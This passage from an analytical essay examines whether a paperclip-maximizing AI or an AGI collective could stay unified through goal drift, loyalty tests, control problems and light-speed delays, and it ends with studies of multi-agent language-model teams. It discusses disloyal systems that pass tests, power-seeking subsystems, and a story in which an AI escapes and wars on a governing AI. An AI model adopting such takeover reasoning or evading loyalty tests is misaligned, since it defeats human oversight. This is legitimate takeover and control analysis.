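or 0.03%, and more computers reduce it further. But this only ensures that the program runs as written. A program that learns has to change, and if its goals are mixed up with its knowledge and habits, as they seem to be in humans, correct learning could change the goals too. Goals also depend on concepts. A factory that has ruled on thousands of odd pieces of bent wire may end up with a different concept of a paperclip from the one it started with. Majority votes correct this kind of drift when it is random. They don't help if every copy learns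 the same wrong lesson from the same evidence.

A reset erases useful learning as well as drift. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore reset systems often when their tasks need little background, and have less experienced copies supervise the others. An engineer might work on a furnace for a year, while copies that are new to the problem must approve each new design. These copies could block a catastrophe even if they couldn't judge every detail. If it was unclear how the original goal applied to a new situation, the system could start several copies of the original mind, give each a different summary of the facts and compare their answers.

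Loyalty tests can miss a disloyal system that behaves well until it sees something its testers could not have produced, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore also try to read a system's internal computations, although they are unsure how far this will be possible. They judge it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to. Nobody has tested this on an institution run by AI. Loyalty tests also work best when the testers are at least as capable as the system they examine. A mature optimizer would easily meet that condition, because its newest modules would no longer be much cleverer than its old ones. Distance would be a greater difficulty, because it delays both supervision and resets.

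### Hanson's objections

Hanson (2011), in *Shulman On Superorgs*, accepted that emulations would exist in great numbers but doubted that they would form superorganisms on the scale of a civilisation. One of his objections is that agents can share values perfectly and still coordinate badly. Two mining modules that both want as many paperclips as possible may send ships to the same asteroid because neither knows the other's plans. People with very different values, meanwhile, coordinate through trade every day. The objection applies to a designed optimizer as much as to emulations, because it concerns information. A shared goal gives modules a reason to tell each other the truth, but they still have to learn the facts and send them in time.

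Hanson also questioned an assumption he saw behind Shulman's argument, that a mind's values fit in a small file that can be copied into every part of a large system. Values may be hard to separate from the rest of a mind, and when parts adapt to different local conditions, their values may change too. Those differences could be hard to find and remove. This is a serious problem for emulations, since nobody designed the human brain with a separate place for its values. The objection is weaker for a designed optimizer, which could write its goal down, as Omohundro expected it to do, but its modules would still have to interpret it.

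His evidence about scale carries over less well. Values are more uniform within one brain than within a family or a species, and more uniform in a firm than in a nation. Even if emulations had reasons to share values more widely, he expected groups only somewhat larger than today's, not a single one. He did expect clusters of copies, because if one intensively trained emulation is the best at some range of tasks, its copies will do all the work in that range. They will also find it a little easier to coordinate. But firms and nations, like Palladium's military branches, consist of people with loyalties of their own, whereas a furnace module built to maximize paperclips has none. Checking for drift would still take work, which increases with the number of parts and the variety of their surroundings.

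Hanson's point about loyalty training depends entirely on facts about human brains. Genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so he thought that making them even more loyal would probably weaken some other trait, such as mental agility. Nothing suggests that a mind designed from scratch would have the same trade-off.

A further objection is that using short-lived copies of a single mind would greatly reduce innovation. Copies that work on different tasks learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they learn into one mind. The best all-rounder also wouldn't be the best at each task. If a specialist scores 100 at its own job and 40 at any other, while the best all-rounder scores 80 at everything, a system that uses only the all-rounder produces a fifth less than one that uses a specialist for each job.

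Any system would lose something by giving up specialists, but it can avoid this loss by keeping a separate saved state for each job. Shulman's procedure for longer tasks already includes saving a copy after it has learned something. A system with 10,000 jobs would have to test 10,000 states for loyalty, but each test would cover every copy made from that state, however many there were. Reduced innovation would harm a growing economy much more than a mature optimizer, which has few discoveries left to make.

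Hanson's best argument about emulations is that property, contracts and trade would supply most of the gains Shulman described. An emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end its life when it could no longer pay for its computing. Farmers have long faced a similar threat, since those who couldn't get enough food from their land starved. A society of emulations would need property rights anyway to stop theft by unrelated emulations, and Hanson thought that extending them to copies of the same person would take few resources compared with maintaining shared values. For a mature optimizer without rivals, however, courts and contracts would be what used extra resources, because its modules share a final goal from the start. It might still use prices to decide where energy was most useful.

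### Merging what separate copies have learned

In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) were more hopeful than Hanson about joining minds. They proposed linking brains the way 200–250 million nerve fibres link the two halves of one brain. By comparison, an implant they cite that let a person control a robotic hand by thought had 96 electrodes. An economist and a physicist joined this way could notice a connection between their fields that neither would have known to ask about. A direct link would probably leave the pair with only one stream of attention, so Sotala and Valpola suggested an artificial extension of the brain in which several streams could run at once and share a single memory. Two emulations on the same computer would be easier to link, because a connection between their brains might be essentially the same as one within either brain.

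At the extreme, minds would exchange memories until they all knew nearly the same things and differed only in their core preferences. This requires transferring knowledge without preferences, which is close to the separability that Hanson doubted. Sotala and Valpola also describe obstacles that come from the preferences themselves. Two communists might merge and discover after further study that one favours Leninism and the other Maoism. An enemy might build a flawed mind to join a group and damage it. Even minds with the same core preferences might interact in unexpected ways and develop new ones. Modules that shared one goal would face less risk from hidden disagreements and sabotage, but they could still develop new preferences.

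Merging neural networks is technically difficult even when there is no conflict to resolve, because networks that have learned the same thing may store it in different places. Suppose two tiny networks both return whatever number they receive. Each has two internal channels. The first network sends the number through channel one and the second sends it through channel two, with a weight of 1 on the way in and on the way out. Averaging the two networks gives every connection a weight of one half, so each channel passes on a quarter of the number and the merged network returns only half of it.

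Shi and colleagues kept FlexOlmo's separately trained experts compatible by training each one alongside the same frozen model. But the experts remain separate networks, so this method avoids the merger into a single mind that Hanson discussed.

### Bostrom's mindless outsourcers

A system could also copy only the parts of a mind that a job requires. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagined emulated people doing this to their own minds. Once engineers could isolate the modules of one mind and connect them to another's, an emulation would not need to know arithmetic, because it could rent an arithmetic module whenever it did its accounts. It could also hire a language module to phrase its thoughts and an executive module to manage its life according to its goals. Emulations that preferred to do these things themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, would be less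 efficient, and those that rented modules would replace them over time.

Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so the market would favour standardisation. If a thousand kinds of module all have to communicate, there are 499,500 pairs, and each pair might need its own translator, whereas a single standard would require only a thousand interfaces. Bostrom expected that there might be several standards, with some modules specialising in translation between them.

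Bostrom cautioned that a mathematics module might work well only if it was tailored to a particular language module, and that both might have to fit the executive module. Standardisation could then be almost unworkable, and the most efficient unit might still be roughly equivalent to a human mind. But he saw no compelling reason to be confident of this. Human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, whose parts can't be copied at will or connected at high speed to parts of other brains.

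For background, he pointed to the economic literature on why firms exist, which began with Ronald Coase's work on the costs of using a market. A company hires staff instead of buying each hour of work separately because finding sellers and agreeing on terms is expensive. A mature optimizer would face a similar choice even without a market. Two modules that exchange a thousand messages a second would justify a custom connection, while two factories that exchange a report once a year could use a standard format. The optimizer would probably end up with clusters of closely fitted parts, connected to each other by standard links.

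Bostrom's main worry was that such a world could be rich, clever and extremely complex without containing anyone conscious. We don't usually think that a corporation is conscious over and above the people in it, or that a surgeon who removes a faulty module from a brain harms anyone except perhaps the patient. If outsourcing left only modules too simple to be conscious and networks that were not conscious either, the result would be what he called an "uninhabited society". He didn't object to machines replacing biological humans, provided the machines were conscious and their welfare mattered.

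He presented this as a possibility, and his argument doesn't show that a network of modules would lack experience. But the possibility is a problem for anyone who hopes that specialised machinery would give a paperclip future some value. A market in modules would be about as varied internally as a system can be, but the pressure for efficiency that produced this variety could also eliminate conscious minds.

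Modules can also behave unexpectedly in combination, even when careful checking has ensured that each copy matches the original. As a safeguard, Bostrom suggested that an emulation could copy itself before making a change and give the copy authority to reverse the change within a set time. The copy would serve as a saved state for catching drift from redesign, as Shulman used one to remove drift from experience.

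### The maximizer's own control problem

Specialised parts could be dangerous to the system that builds them. The economist Joshua Gans made this the basis of an argument that a paperclip maximizer might never seize the world's resources. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, started from a "jungle" model of the economy, in which any agent can take everything from a weaker one. Humans have strengths s from 0 to 1, and a person of strength s holds resources f(s). If the AI pays a cost c(y) to reach strength y, it ends up with

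$$R(y) = \int_0^y f(s)\,ds - c(y).$$

Suppose f(s) is always 10 and the cost is 3y². More strength then always brings in more than it costs, so the AI increases y to 1, takes everything and has 7 units left for paperclips. If the cost is 10y², the AI stops at y = 0.5 with 2.5 units left, and half of humanity keeps its property.

Gans then added two assumptions. An AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with targeted goals, and gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power. The paperclip AI then faces the same control problem as the humans who built it. By Gans's definition, a control problem arises when a new AI has different interests from its creator, is more powerful than the creator, and wants more resources than the creator and everyone else no stronger than it hold together. A specialist in power meets all these conditions. It would take the paperclip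 AI's resources and use them to gain more power, so the paperclip AI would make no paperclips. The paperclip AI foresees this and leaves the specialist switched off, but it switches on research AIs because they have no power to take anything from it. Gans concluded that such a system would obtain resources only through voluntary trade.

Gans answered the objection that the paperclip AI could build a specialist to collect resources and hand them over. He argued that the specialist could never be certain its work was finished. Because switching itself off would be irreversible, it would keep gathering power in case it was needed, using up resources that its creator wanted for paperclips.

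This answer doesn't work if the specialist's final goal is the total number of paperclips, since it would also count the wasted resources as a loss. Its interests would then match its creator's, and Gans's definition of a control problem would no longer apply. Emulated humans can't rely on shared goals to the same extent because, as Finnveden and colleagues point out, people's goals are partly about themselves. Two copies of one person may each pursue their own happiness and come into conflict.

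Gans recognised that his conclusion depends on whether an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goal, a question he left open. In a later column, *AI and the paperclip problem* (2018), he wrote that the apocalypse would again be possible if AIs solved the control problem with perfect confidence. A maximizer would not need perfect confidence. If a specialist had a 1% chance of turning on its creator and a 99% chance of multiplying paperclip production by a thousand, switching it on would still raise expected production 990-fold.

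The argument is more useful as a guide to how a maximizer would distribute goals among its parts. Modules that controlled weapons or energy supplies would need to share the maximizer's final goal, and the safest candidates would be copies of a mind it had already tested. It could safely give weak modules narrow goals, because it could withhold resources from them, so goals would differ most among the least powerful parts.

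### One mind or a billion

In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo (2020) considered systems in which every member is a general intelligence. Even a developer that trains only one AGI will have strong incentives to run many copies and let them share what they learn. Ngo compared the result to humanity as seen by chimpanzees, who lost control of their world to millions of people learning from one another rather than to a single clever human. Unlike Drexler's services, the members of a collective would be fairly similar, and each could fill many roles. They might also have large-scale goals of their own, because nobody would have trained them together on a single objective.

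Ngo thought that a collective could reorganise itself more easily than a single mind, since rewriting rules for cooperation is easier than redesigning a brain. But the parts of a single mind would fit together more closely, and he suggested that a human with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together. A collective would also be harder to retrain. When a whole group succeeds or fails, it is difficult to tell which member was responsible. A member that starts learning a new skill may also disrupt the others, and the resulting loss of reward trains it to stop.

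Ngo expected a collective to be less goal-directed than an equally intelligent single system, because its members might pull in different directions, although competition among them could have the opposite effect. This expectation doesn't apply to copies that share one final goal. In the discussion below the post, he also doubted that easier coordination would matter much among competing AGIs, since differences in their intelligence would matter more. Copies of one mind differ little in intelligence, so coordination would account for more of what the group could achieve.

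Donald Hobson, a commenter, doubted that there is a sharp line between one AI and many, and proposed some tests. One is whether the parts have different final goals and therefore reasons to outwit each other. Another is whether two halves of the system would both continue to pursue goals if someone cut every cable between them. A mature optimizer made of copies would be one AI by the first test and many by the second. Hobson also pointed out that similarity comes in degrees. Two AIs may be bit-for-bit identical, have the same network but different memories, or descend from a common ancestor through separate training. Shulman's resets keep copies close to identical, while specialisation makes them less alike.

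The narrator of one short story is a billion copies of one model and insists that it is a single mind. A central hub gathers what the copies learn and sends improvements back to them all. For a time, the hub gives too much weight to copies with eventful experiences, and the whole system becomes more willing to take risks, although no individual copy wanted that. Any real system that combines its copies' lessons would also need a rule for weighting them, and a biased rule could change the behaviour of the whole even if every copy passed its loyalty test.

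## Computers the size of planets and galaxies

A hub that gathers lessons from a billion copies has to wait for those lessons to arrive. No signal travels faster than light, so the wait grows with the size of the system, and fast parts can do a great deal of work in the meantime. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, compared the time a signal needs to cross a system with the time its parts need for one step of their work:

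$$S=\frac{\text{length}}{\text{signal speed}\times\text{time per step}}.$$

If S is high, each part takes many steps before a signal reaches it from the other side of the system. He roughly estimated S at about 1 for a human brain, about 3 for the Internet of 1999, and 0.01 or less for a microprocessor.

### A mind three metres across

Sandberg's later note on planet-sized computers, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, gives the average time for light to travel between two random points in a sphere of radius R. With c for the speed of light, it is

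$$\bar t=\frac{36R}{35c}.$$

Jupiter's radius is about 70,000 kilometres, so an average message would take about 0.24 seconds to arrive. A component that takes one step per nanosecond would take some 240 million steps in that time, and as many again before it got an answer.

Signals take up to about 100 milliseconds to cross the brain, and neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, so the longest delays last about ten neural cycles. A machine with nanosecond steps and the same ratio could be at most three metres across, the distance light travels in ten nanoseconds.

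A larger machine could keep the ratio by running more slowly. Light needs 0.47 seconds to cross Jupiter, so a mind of that size would have to take about 21 steps a second. This might suit a mature optimizer, which has billions of years to think, and slow computing also produces less heat. In one of the note's examples, running at about 3% of full speed cuts the heat from each cubic metre by a factor of a thousand. The largest sphere that can cool itself by radiating from its surface grows from a radius of 470 metres to 470 kilometres. Signals also have more time per step, so each region that can stay synchronised becomes about 32 times wider. But the whole sphere is 1,000 times wider, so it contains about 32,000 times as many of these regions and is less unified than before.

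Sandberg conjectured that a hierarchy with more levels than the human brain's could hold a much larger mind together. People react quickly although their brains as a whole are slow, because low-level systems handle most perception and movement while slower systems step in to regulate them. The top level of a larger mind might not notice its own slowness, since people credit their conscious minds with actions that lower-level processes began several hundred milliseconds earlier. A planet-sized mind could therefore seem unified to itself even if its top level learned of most decisions after other parts had made them. Sandberg's argument here relies on experiments by Benjamin Libet, whose interpretation researchers still dispute.

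### Zeus, a planet full of cables

Sandberg also sketched a planet-sized computer, which he called Zeus. It is a nearly solid sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. A shield protects it from radiation, and fusion reactors outside the shield supply power. Its basic unit is a node that takes one picosecond per step and is 0.3 millimetres wide, the distance light travels in that time. Each node has about 100 links, roughly 99 to nearby nodes and one to a distant part of the sphere, so a message can get from any node to any other through a few intermediaries.

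The distant links take up almost all the space. Each has a cross-section of only 10⁻¹⁴ square metres, but on average it is about 12,000 kilometres long, so its volume is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ cubic metres. Two nodes share each link, which leaves 6 × 10⁻⁸ cubic metres of cable per node, while the node itself occupies 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹. The cables therefore need about 2,200 times as much room as the nodes, or more than 99.9% of the volume. All the processing and memory fits in an outer layer 1,350 metres thick. The layer has room for about 5 × 10²⁸ nodes. (Sandberg gives 5 × 10³⁷, which must be a slip, because that many would not fit inside the planet.)

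A wider sphere would have a layer of the same thickness, because its cables would be proportionally longer, so the number of nodes would grow only with the surface area. If one link in 10,000 went to a distant node, instead of one in 100, the cables would need only about 22 times as much room as the nodes, and the planet could hold roughly a hundred times as many nodes. Messages would pass through more intermediate nodes, however. A monolithic architecture, in which every part can quickly exchange messages with every other, uses space for cables that a more modular one could fill with processors.

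Even with all these cables, S is about 4 × 10¹⁰ for Zeus, and Sandberg assumed that each node would act as a semi-independent unit. Such a node can work without waiting for the rest, but it need not have aims of its own. The exact proportions depend on the cable width and the number of links, which he chose for illustration. In a later note, he expects planet-sized computers to be slow or mostly storage, and finds asteroid-sized ones far easier to build.

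### From a star to regions that can never meet

Uranos, another of his designs, is a swarm of separate machines that surrounds a star at the Earth's distance from the Sun. Signals between distant machines take 660 seconds on average. The swarm has plenty of energy but runs hot, so Sandberg suggested using it for processing and keeping cold machines like Zeus farther out as archives. Heat alone can therefore give a system with one goal a reason to build different kinds of parts.

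Small size doesn't guarantee a low S. His third design, Chronos, packs half a star cluster's mass into a sphere of quark matter about 100 kilometres in size, yet its S is 3 × 10²⁰ because nuclear reactions are so fast. Delays also matter relative to outside events, and they grow with distance. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across, so a civilisation of machines on the far side would have that many years to change before an order reached it.

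Orders cannot reach some places beyond the galaxy, because the space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) examines how this limits a civilisation that spreads as far as it can. A signal sent today can only ever reach the galaxies that now lie within 16.5 billion light years, of which there are about 20 billion. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places the boundary at the same redshift as Ord (redshift measures how much expansion has stretched a galaxy's light) and notes that most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it.

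A probe that has to report back can go only half as far. A sphere with half the radius has an eighth of the volume, so a centre on Earth could receive reports from probes in about 2.5 billion of those galaxies. Its probes could reach the other 17.5 billion, but their reports would never get back. In about 150 billion years, expansion will also cut off our Local Group of 55 galaxies from its nearest neighbours, and other groups will become isolated at around the same time. Until then, neighbouring groups could exchange messages and replies hundreds of times.

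| Scale | Signal delay | One goal | One controller | Shared knowledge | One design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three metres | 10 nanoseconds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jupiter | 0.24 seconds on average | Yes | For choices that can wait a second | Yes, slightly out of date | Yes, at some cost |
| Swarm round a star | 11 minutes on average | Yes | For plans, not reactions | Archives and finished results | Yes, at some cost |
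| Galaxy | Up to 100,000 years | If the parts don't drift | For very slow plans | Only old knowledge | If the parts keep to it |
| Regions out of contact | No signal arrives | If it was fixed beforehand | No | Only what they took with them | If neither changes it |

A single controller is the first kind of unity to fail as a computer grows, because reports must come in and orders must go out before the situation changes. Shared knowledge can tolerate longer delays, since an old discovery about metallurgy is still useful. A shared goal or design needs no further messages once every part has a copy, so either could survive complete separation. But a single design would make a cold archive and a hot processor use the same parts, which would suit neither very well.

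The limits of contact differ from outpost to outpost. Two outposts near opposite edges of the reachable region could never exchange a signal, but each could compare furnaces with its neighbours, and those neighbours with theirs. Practices could then vary gradually along the chain, and no part of the system could compare the two ends. Sandberg mentions traversable wormholes as a way to keep such a system together, though nobody knows whether they can exist. These limits also depend on the standard model of cosmology. *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) points out that the future would be different if dark energy, which accelerates the expansion of the universe, changes in strength over time, and Ord makes a similar reservation.

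### Teams with one goal and different information

Economists have a theory of groups whose members want the same thing but know different things. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, who developed it from the 1950s onwards, called such a group a team. Its members have to decide what each should do with the information it has and which messages are worth sending.

Suppose two mines share a smelter that jams if it gets more than one shipment. Each mine is equally likely to have rich ore, enough for 10 paperclips, or poor ore, enough for 4, and neither knows what the other has. If each ships only when its ore is rich, exactly one shipment arrives half the time, and the average is 5 paperclips. If one mine always ships and the other never does, the average is 7, and no other fixed rule does better. If the mines could compare their ore first, they would ship the better load and average 8.5, so comparing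 is worthwhile only if it uses fewer resources than it takes to make 1.5 paperclips.

Even if the two mines were identical machines with identical goals, the best arrangement would give them different roles. Hanson observed that modules with the same goal might send ships to the same asteroid. A rule agreed in advance prevents this without further messages, so a shared plan can partly replace a controller that is too far away.

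In *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, Arrow and Radner (1979) studied a larger team. In one arrangement, a resource manager with full information divides supplies among many production processes, and each process's manager makes a further decision using only local information. A paperclip maximizer could work this way around a star, with a central planner assigning energy to the ironworks and each ironworks adjusting its own furnaces.

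### How a hierarchy adds a thousand numbers

Even information that has arrived takes time to process. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, represented managers as processors of limited capacity and judged a network by how many processors it used and how long it took. If each processor can add one number per step, the fastest network of P processors adds N numbers in

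$$T=\frac{N}{P}+\log_2 P$$

steps. One processor needs 1,024 steps to add 1,024 numbers. With 32 processors, each first adds 32 numbers, which takes 32 steps. Sixteen of them then add in a total from one of the others, after which eight do the same, then four, two and one. These five steps bring the total to 37.

*Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I* (Schulte and Grüner, 2003) compares Radner's network with more regular hierarchies. If one manager waits for 32 subordinates to finish and then adds their totals, the job takes 64 steps. A pyramid of 31 processors in which every manager has two subordinates takes 72. Radner's network is faster because every processor, including the one at the top, starts on the raw numbers at once. But adding processors eventually stops saving time. The job takes 11 steps with either 512 or 1,024 processors.

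Schulte and Grüner then let the processors make mistakes while choosing the best of many options, and Radner's network was also the most accurate of the three hierarchies. Suppose there are 1,024 furnace designs and each comparison has a 1% chance of rejecting the better one. A single processor that remembers only its current favourite has about a 10% chance of ending with the best design, because the best design, if it comes up early, has to survive hundreds of comparisons. In Radner's network of 32 processors, no design faces more than 36 comparisons, and the chance rises to about 81%. This improvement comes from the order of the comparisons, so one processor with enough memory could make the same comparisons and be just as accurate, but more slowly.

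Radner's count of steps also leaves out the distance between processors. Five rounds of messages across Jupiter would take about 1.2 seconds, long enough for a single processor doing one addition per nanosecond to add 1.2 billion numbers. Spreading the work over a planet therefore makes sense only for enormous jobs or for data that is already spread out.

Delay matters more when the data keeps changing. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1996) describes a case in which it is best for a single manager to make each decision, even if additional managers cost nothing. Reading a subordinate's summary takes time the manager could spend on fresh data, and the summary is worth less when the environment changes quickly. *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation* (Van Zandt) finds that a hierarchy can be larger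 if decisions move to lower levels, which act on less complete but more recent information. Accumulated delay and administrative costs still limit its size.

These results suggest that a mature optimizer would control fast-changing things locally and could plan slow-changing ones from far away. A furnace needs a controller nearby because its conditions change quickly. A star like the Sun burns for about ten billion years, so a report on its fuel is barely out of date after 100,000 years, and one planner could schedule the mining of a whole galaxy's stars. The levels need not form a strict chain of command. According to *Hierarchies and information-processing organizations*, the most economical network for many problems is not a hierarchy, because giving each subordinate only one superior often leaves some capacity unused.

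### A story about quarrelling probes

*The Last Paperclip*, an online short story, depicts how delay might affect a paperclip maximizer's unity. As fiction, it shows what its author found plausible but is not evidence of what would happen. One reader took it for a reply to Yudkowsky's view that a universe of paperclips would be boring.

In the story, a man living on a comet tells an AI to "make paperclips" and forgets the line of code that would give it human values. The AI escapes, fights a war against the benevolent AI that governs the solar system, and spreads through the universe. Its parts are too far apart to stay synchronised, and their values drift a little, so that they prefer different designs of probe. Because nobody can establish which design is best, these disputes occasionally turn into "pseudo religious wars", though never large enough to threaten paperclip production.

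Parts with the same goal and the same prior (the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence) might have little reason to fight over probes, though they could disagree for a while because each would have seen different things. Suppose two regions can each make 100 units of paperclips, and each expects its own design to raise output by 5%. Conquering the other region would then seem to add 5 units. If the war destroyed 10 units, the attacker would lose by its own estimate. A conquest that destroyed less than 5 units could still look worthwhile, but the attacker should also treat the defender's confidence in its own design as evidence. Agreement theorems imply that ideal reasoners with the same prior could not knowingly go on disagreeing.

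Real machines would be less than ideal, and some calculations would take too long to finish. But a message always travels at least as fast as a warship, so any two regions close enough to fight could exchange their evidence first. If the question is unanswerable, as it is in the story, neither side would gain much by winning.

Reliability would also be a reason to keep both designs. If each has a 60% chance of surviving the journey to another galaxy, and they fail independently, sending both gives an 84% chance that at least one arrives. The story's premise therefore makes lasting differences in method quite plausible, perhaps even regional cultures of probe-building, but it doesn't give the regions a good reason for war.

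War between the parts is easier to explain if they suspect each other of drift. A region that sees its neighbour building strange probes has to judge whether the neighbour knows something new or has stopped caring about paperclips. If it has stopped caring, its explanations might be lies, and attacking early might save a lot of metal.

The story also contains a conflict that doesn't depend on drift. When other material runs out, probes have to turn one another into paperclips, and the one that has made more survives. One probe secretly enjoys winning these encounters, because its instruction is to make paperclips, not to become them. Every probe has the same instruction, but if each applies it only to its own output, each has a different goal. Probes that cared about the total would keep whichever could make more in the future, even a new one that had made hardly any.

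### Could error correction keep the goal fixed?

A reader of the story expected natural selection to take over at this stage, and probes that valued their own survival to kill the rest. Someone replied in the comments that evolution would work only if the probes copied themselves many times, with errors that their descendants inherit and that affect survival. Expansion takes few generations. Ord estimates that 10²¹ to 10²³ stars are within reach, and if every probe builds a thousand copies, eight generations produce 10²⁴ probes, enough for every star. The objection is weaker for the trillions of years that follow, since the story's main character has been rebuilt thousands of times. But rebuilding from a protected master copy would keep errors from accumulating.

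Cryptographic signatures, which the comment also mentions, could catch errors in the goal itself. Each probe could calculate a 256-bit fingerprint of its stored goal and run only if the result matched the original. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints. If a probe at each of 10²³ stars checked an accidentally corrupted goal every second for a trillion years, the chance that even one would pass is less than 1 in 10³⁴. Repairs would also need little energy. By Sandberg's figures, erasing one bit at the temperature of deep space takes at least 3 × 10⁻²³ joules. An isolated galaxy could still do all of this, because it would have room for as many checkers and spare copies as the system needed.

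A fingerprint protects the words of the goal but not their interpretation. The maximizer in the story considers plastic paperclips and rejects them as unaesthetic, though nothing in its instruction required this. If it had spread before deciding whether to make plastic clips, one region might have started making them while another dismissed them as waste, even though both had perfect copies of the same two-word command. Resetting copies to a saved state would restore an interpretation only if that state already contained one.

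The maximizer could settle questions about what counts as a paperclip before it began to expand. According to Ord, a delay of a million years puts only about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of range, so the maximizer could think for a very long time and lose little. Parts of the maximizer that were out of contact with each other would still have to decide separately on any case it had failed to foresee.

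## Teams of language models against single models at equal compute

Even parts that work side by side use some of their resources to coordinate. Experimenters can measure this overhead in language models by giving the same job to a single model and to a team. A fair comparison gives both the same amount of computation, or compute, because a team that does ten times as much work should do better even if it is poorly organised.

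Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. An agent here is a language model that works in steps, uses tools such as web search, and chooses its next step in light of the results. The five arrangements were:

- Single: one agent does everything.
- Independent: several agents work without contact, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
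- Centralized: an orchestrator hands out tasks, checks the results and combines them.
- Decentralized: all the agents exchange messages in rounds of discussion until they settle on an answer.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator is in charge, but the other agents can also message each other.

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic worked on four sets of tasks, and eight worked on two more, because Anthropic had retired one of its models by then. Each model worked in five arrangements on each set, for a total of 260 configurations. Tools and instructions stayed the same, and the members of a team had to share the steps that a single agent could use alone. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change for two of the teams.

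| Tasks | Single agent | Centralized team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line jobs | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

The centralized team raised success in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%. The independent team's success in planning was only 17.0%. The decentralized team did best on web research (+9.2%) and office work (+5.6%). The average change across all teams and tasks was −0.3%.

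Financial questions are easy to divide among agents. One can read the news about a merger while another searches company filings and a third studies the effect on operations. A single agent went through such sources one at a time and in less depth. Making a diorite wall in Minecraft, by contrast, means looking up the recipe, moving the blocks into place and then crafting. The centralized team assigned a separate agent to each step, although only the crafting needed one. Kim and colleagues gave the two sets of tasks almost the same complexity score (0.41 and 0.42), so complexity alone doesn't explain the results. Whether each step depends on the one before matters more.

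### What coordination costs

A single agent took 7.2 turns per task on average. Independent teams took 11.4, decentralized teams 26.1, centralized teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. The overhead of a centralized team was therefore (27.7 − 7.2)/7.2, or 285%. From these averages, Kim and colleagues fitted a curve for the number of turns T that a team of n agents needs:

$$T = 2.72\,(n+0.5)^{1.724}.$$

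By this curve, six agents would take about 69 turns and ten would take 157, so coordination work grows faster than team size. The researchers conclude that, on a fixed budget, each agent has too little capacity left for reasoning in teams of more than three or four. Their results with larger teams are less clear-cut, because Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents.

The budgets were probably less equal than described in the paper. Single agents and centralized teams had nearly the same average success rate (46.6% and 46.3%), but single agents had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that the centralized teams used about three times as many tokens. This makes the teams' losses in planning more striking, and some of their gain in financial analysis may come from the extra computation.

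Checking affects how errors spread. Kim and colleagues used records of the agents' work to estimate how much extra effort coordination failures caused, with a single agent counting as 1. This "trace-level error amplification" was 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralized ones. Measured by failed tasks, amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3, so independent teams did not give 17 times as many wrong answers. In the researchers' statistical model, the trace-level measure had no significant effect on success by itself. The independent teams also had no chance to catch mistakes, because the final step only joined their outputs.

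Centralized teams, which use an orchestrator, lost track of established facts less often than agents working alone, at a rate of 8.3% compared with 15.8–25.2%. But more communication channels introduced coordination failures, such as misread messages and clashing assignments, which occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tends to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less room to improve while coordination overhead stays the same. They call this their most robust result, which seems too strong. The effect that passes their strictest test is that success is higher on tasks where single agents do well. The 45% threshold comes from a different effect, the interaction between a single agent's success and team size, which does not pass. In office work,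 single agents succeeded 62.9% of the time and decentralized teams still did better. The threshold is a useful rule of thumb for these tasks, and a current model working alone would exceed it on more of them than the 2025 models did.

The statistical model fits modestly, explaining about 37% of the variation in success among configurations left out of the fitting (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A simpler version that used only the language model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination added little. Still, the full model picked the best of the five arrangements for 87% of the configurations left out, compared with 20% for guessing.

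### Why teams did better on exam questions

A study from May 2026 seems to point the other way. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, gave 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, to Meta's model Llama 3.1 70B. With one attempt per question, it got 64.3% right. The researchers then let each method use up to about 20 times as much compute:

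- In self-consistency, the model answers a question several times and the most common answer wins. The best result was 68.7%.
- In debate, several copies answer, read each other's answers and revise their own. The best result was 70.0%, a lead of 1.3 points over self-consistency.
- In mixture-of-agents, several copies answer, a second layer of copies reads those answers and writes new ones, and so on until one copy writes the final answer. The best result was 71.4%, a lead of 2.7 points. (The method has nothing to do with the routers inside a mixture-of-experts model.)

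The two studies mostly measured different things. An exam question fits in one message, so every copy gets the whole problem. The copies also don't share an environment, such as a Minecraft game, where one copy's actions could spoil another's work. Each copy gets a full attempt, whereas the teams that Kim and colleagues tested had to split a budget meant for one agent.

The two studies also used different baselines. Wunderlich and colleagues used self-consistency, which makes many separate attempts, much like an independent team that votes at the end. They were therefore comparing copies that interact with copies that don't. Kim and colleagues compared a team with one agent that could keep working for longer. The closest method to that agent in the exam study was self-refinement, in which one model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own answer, and it did worse than a single attempt.

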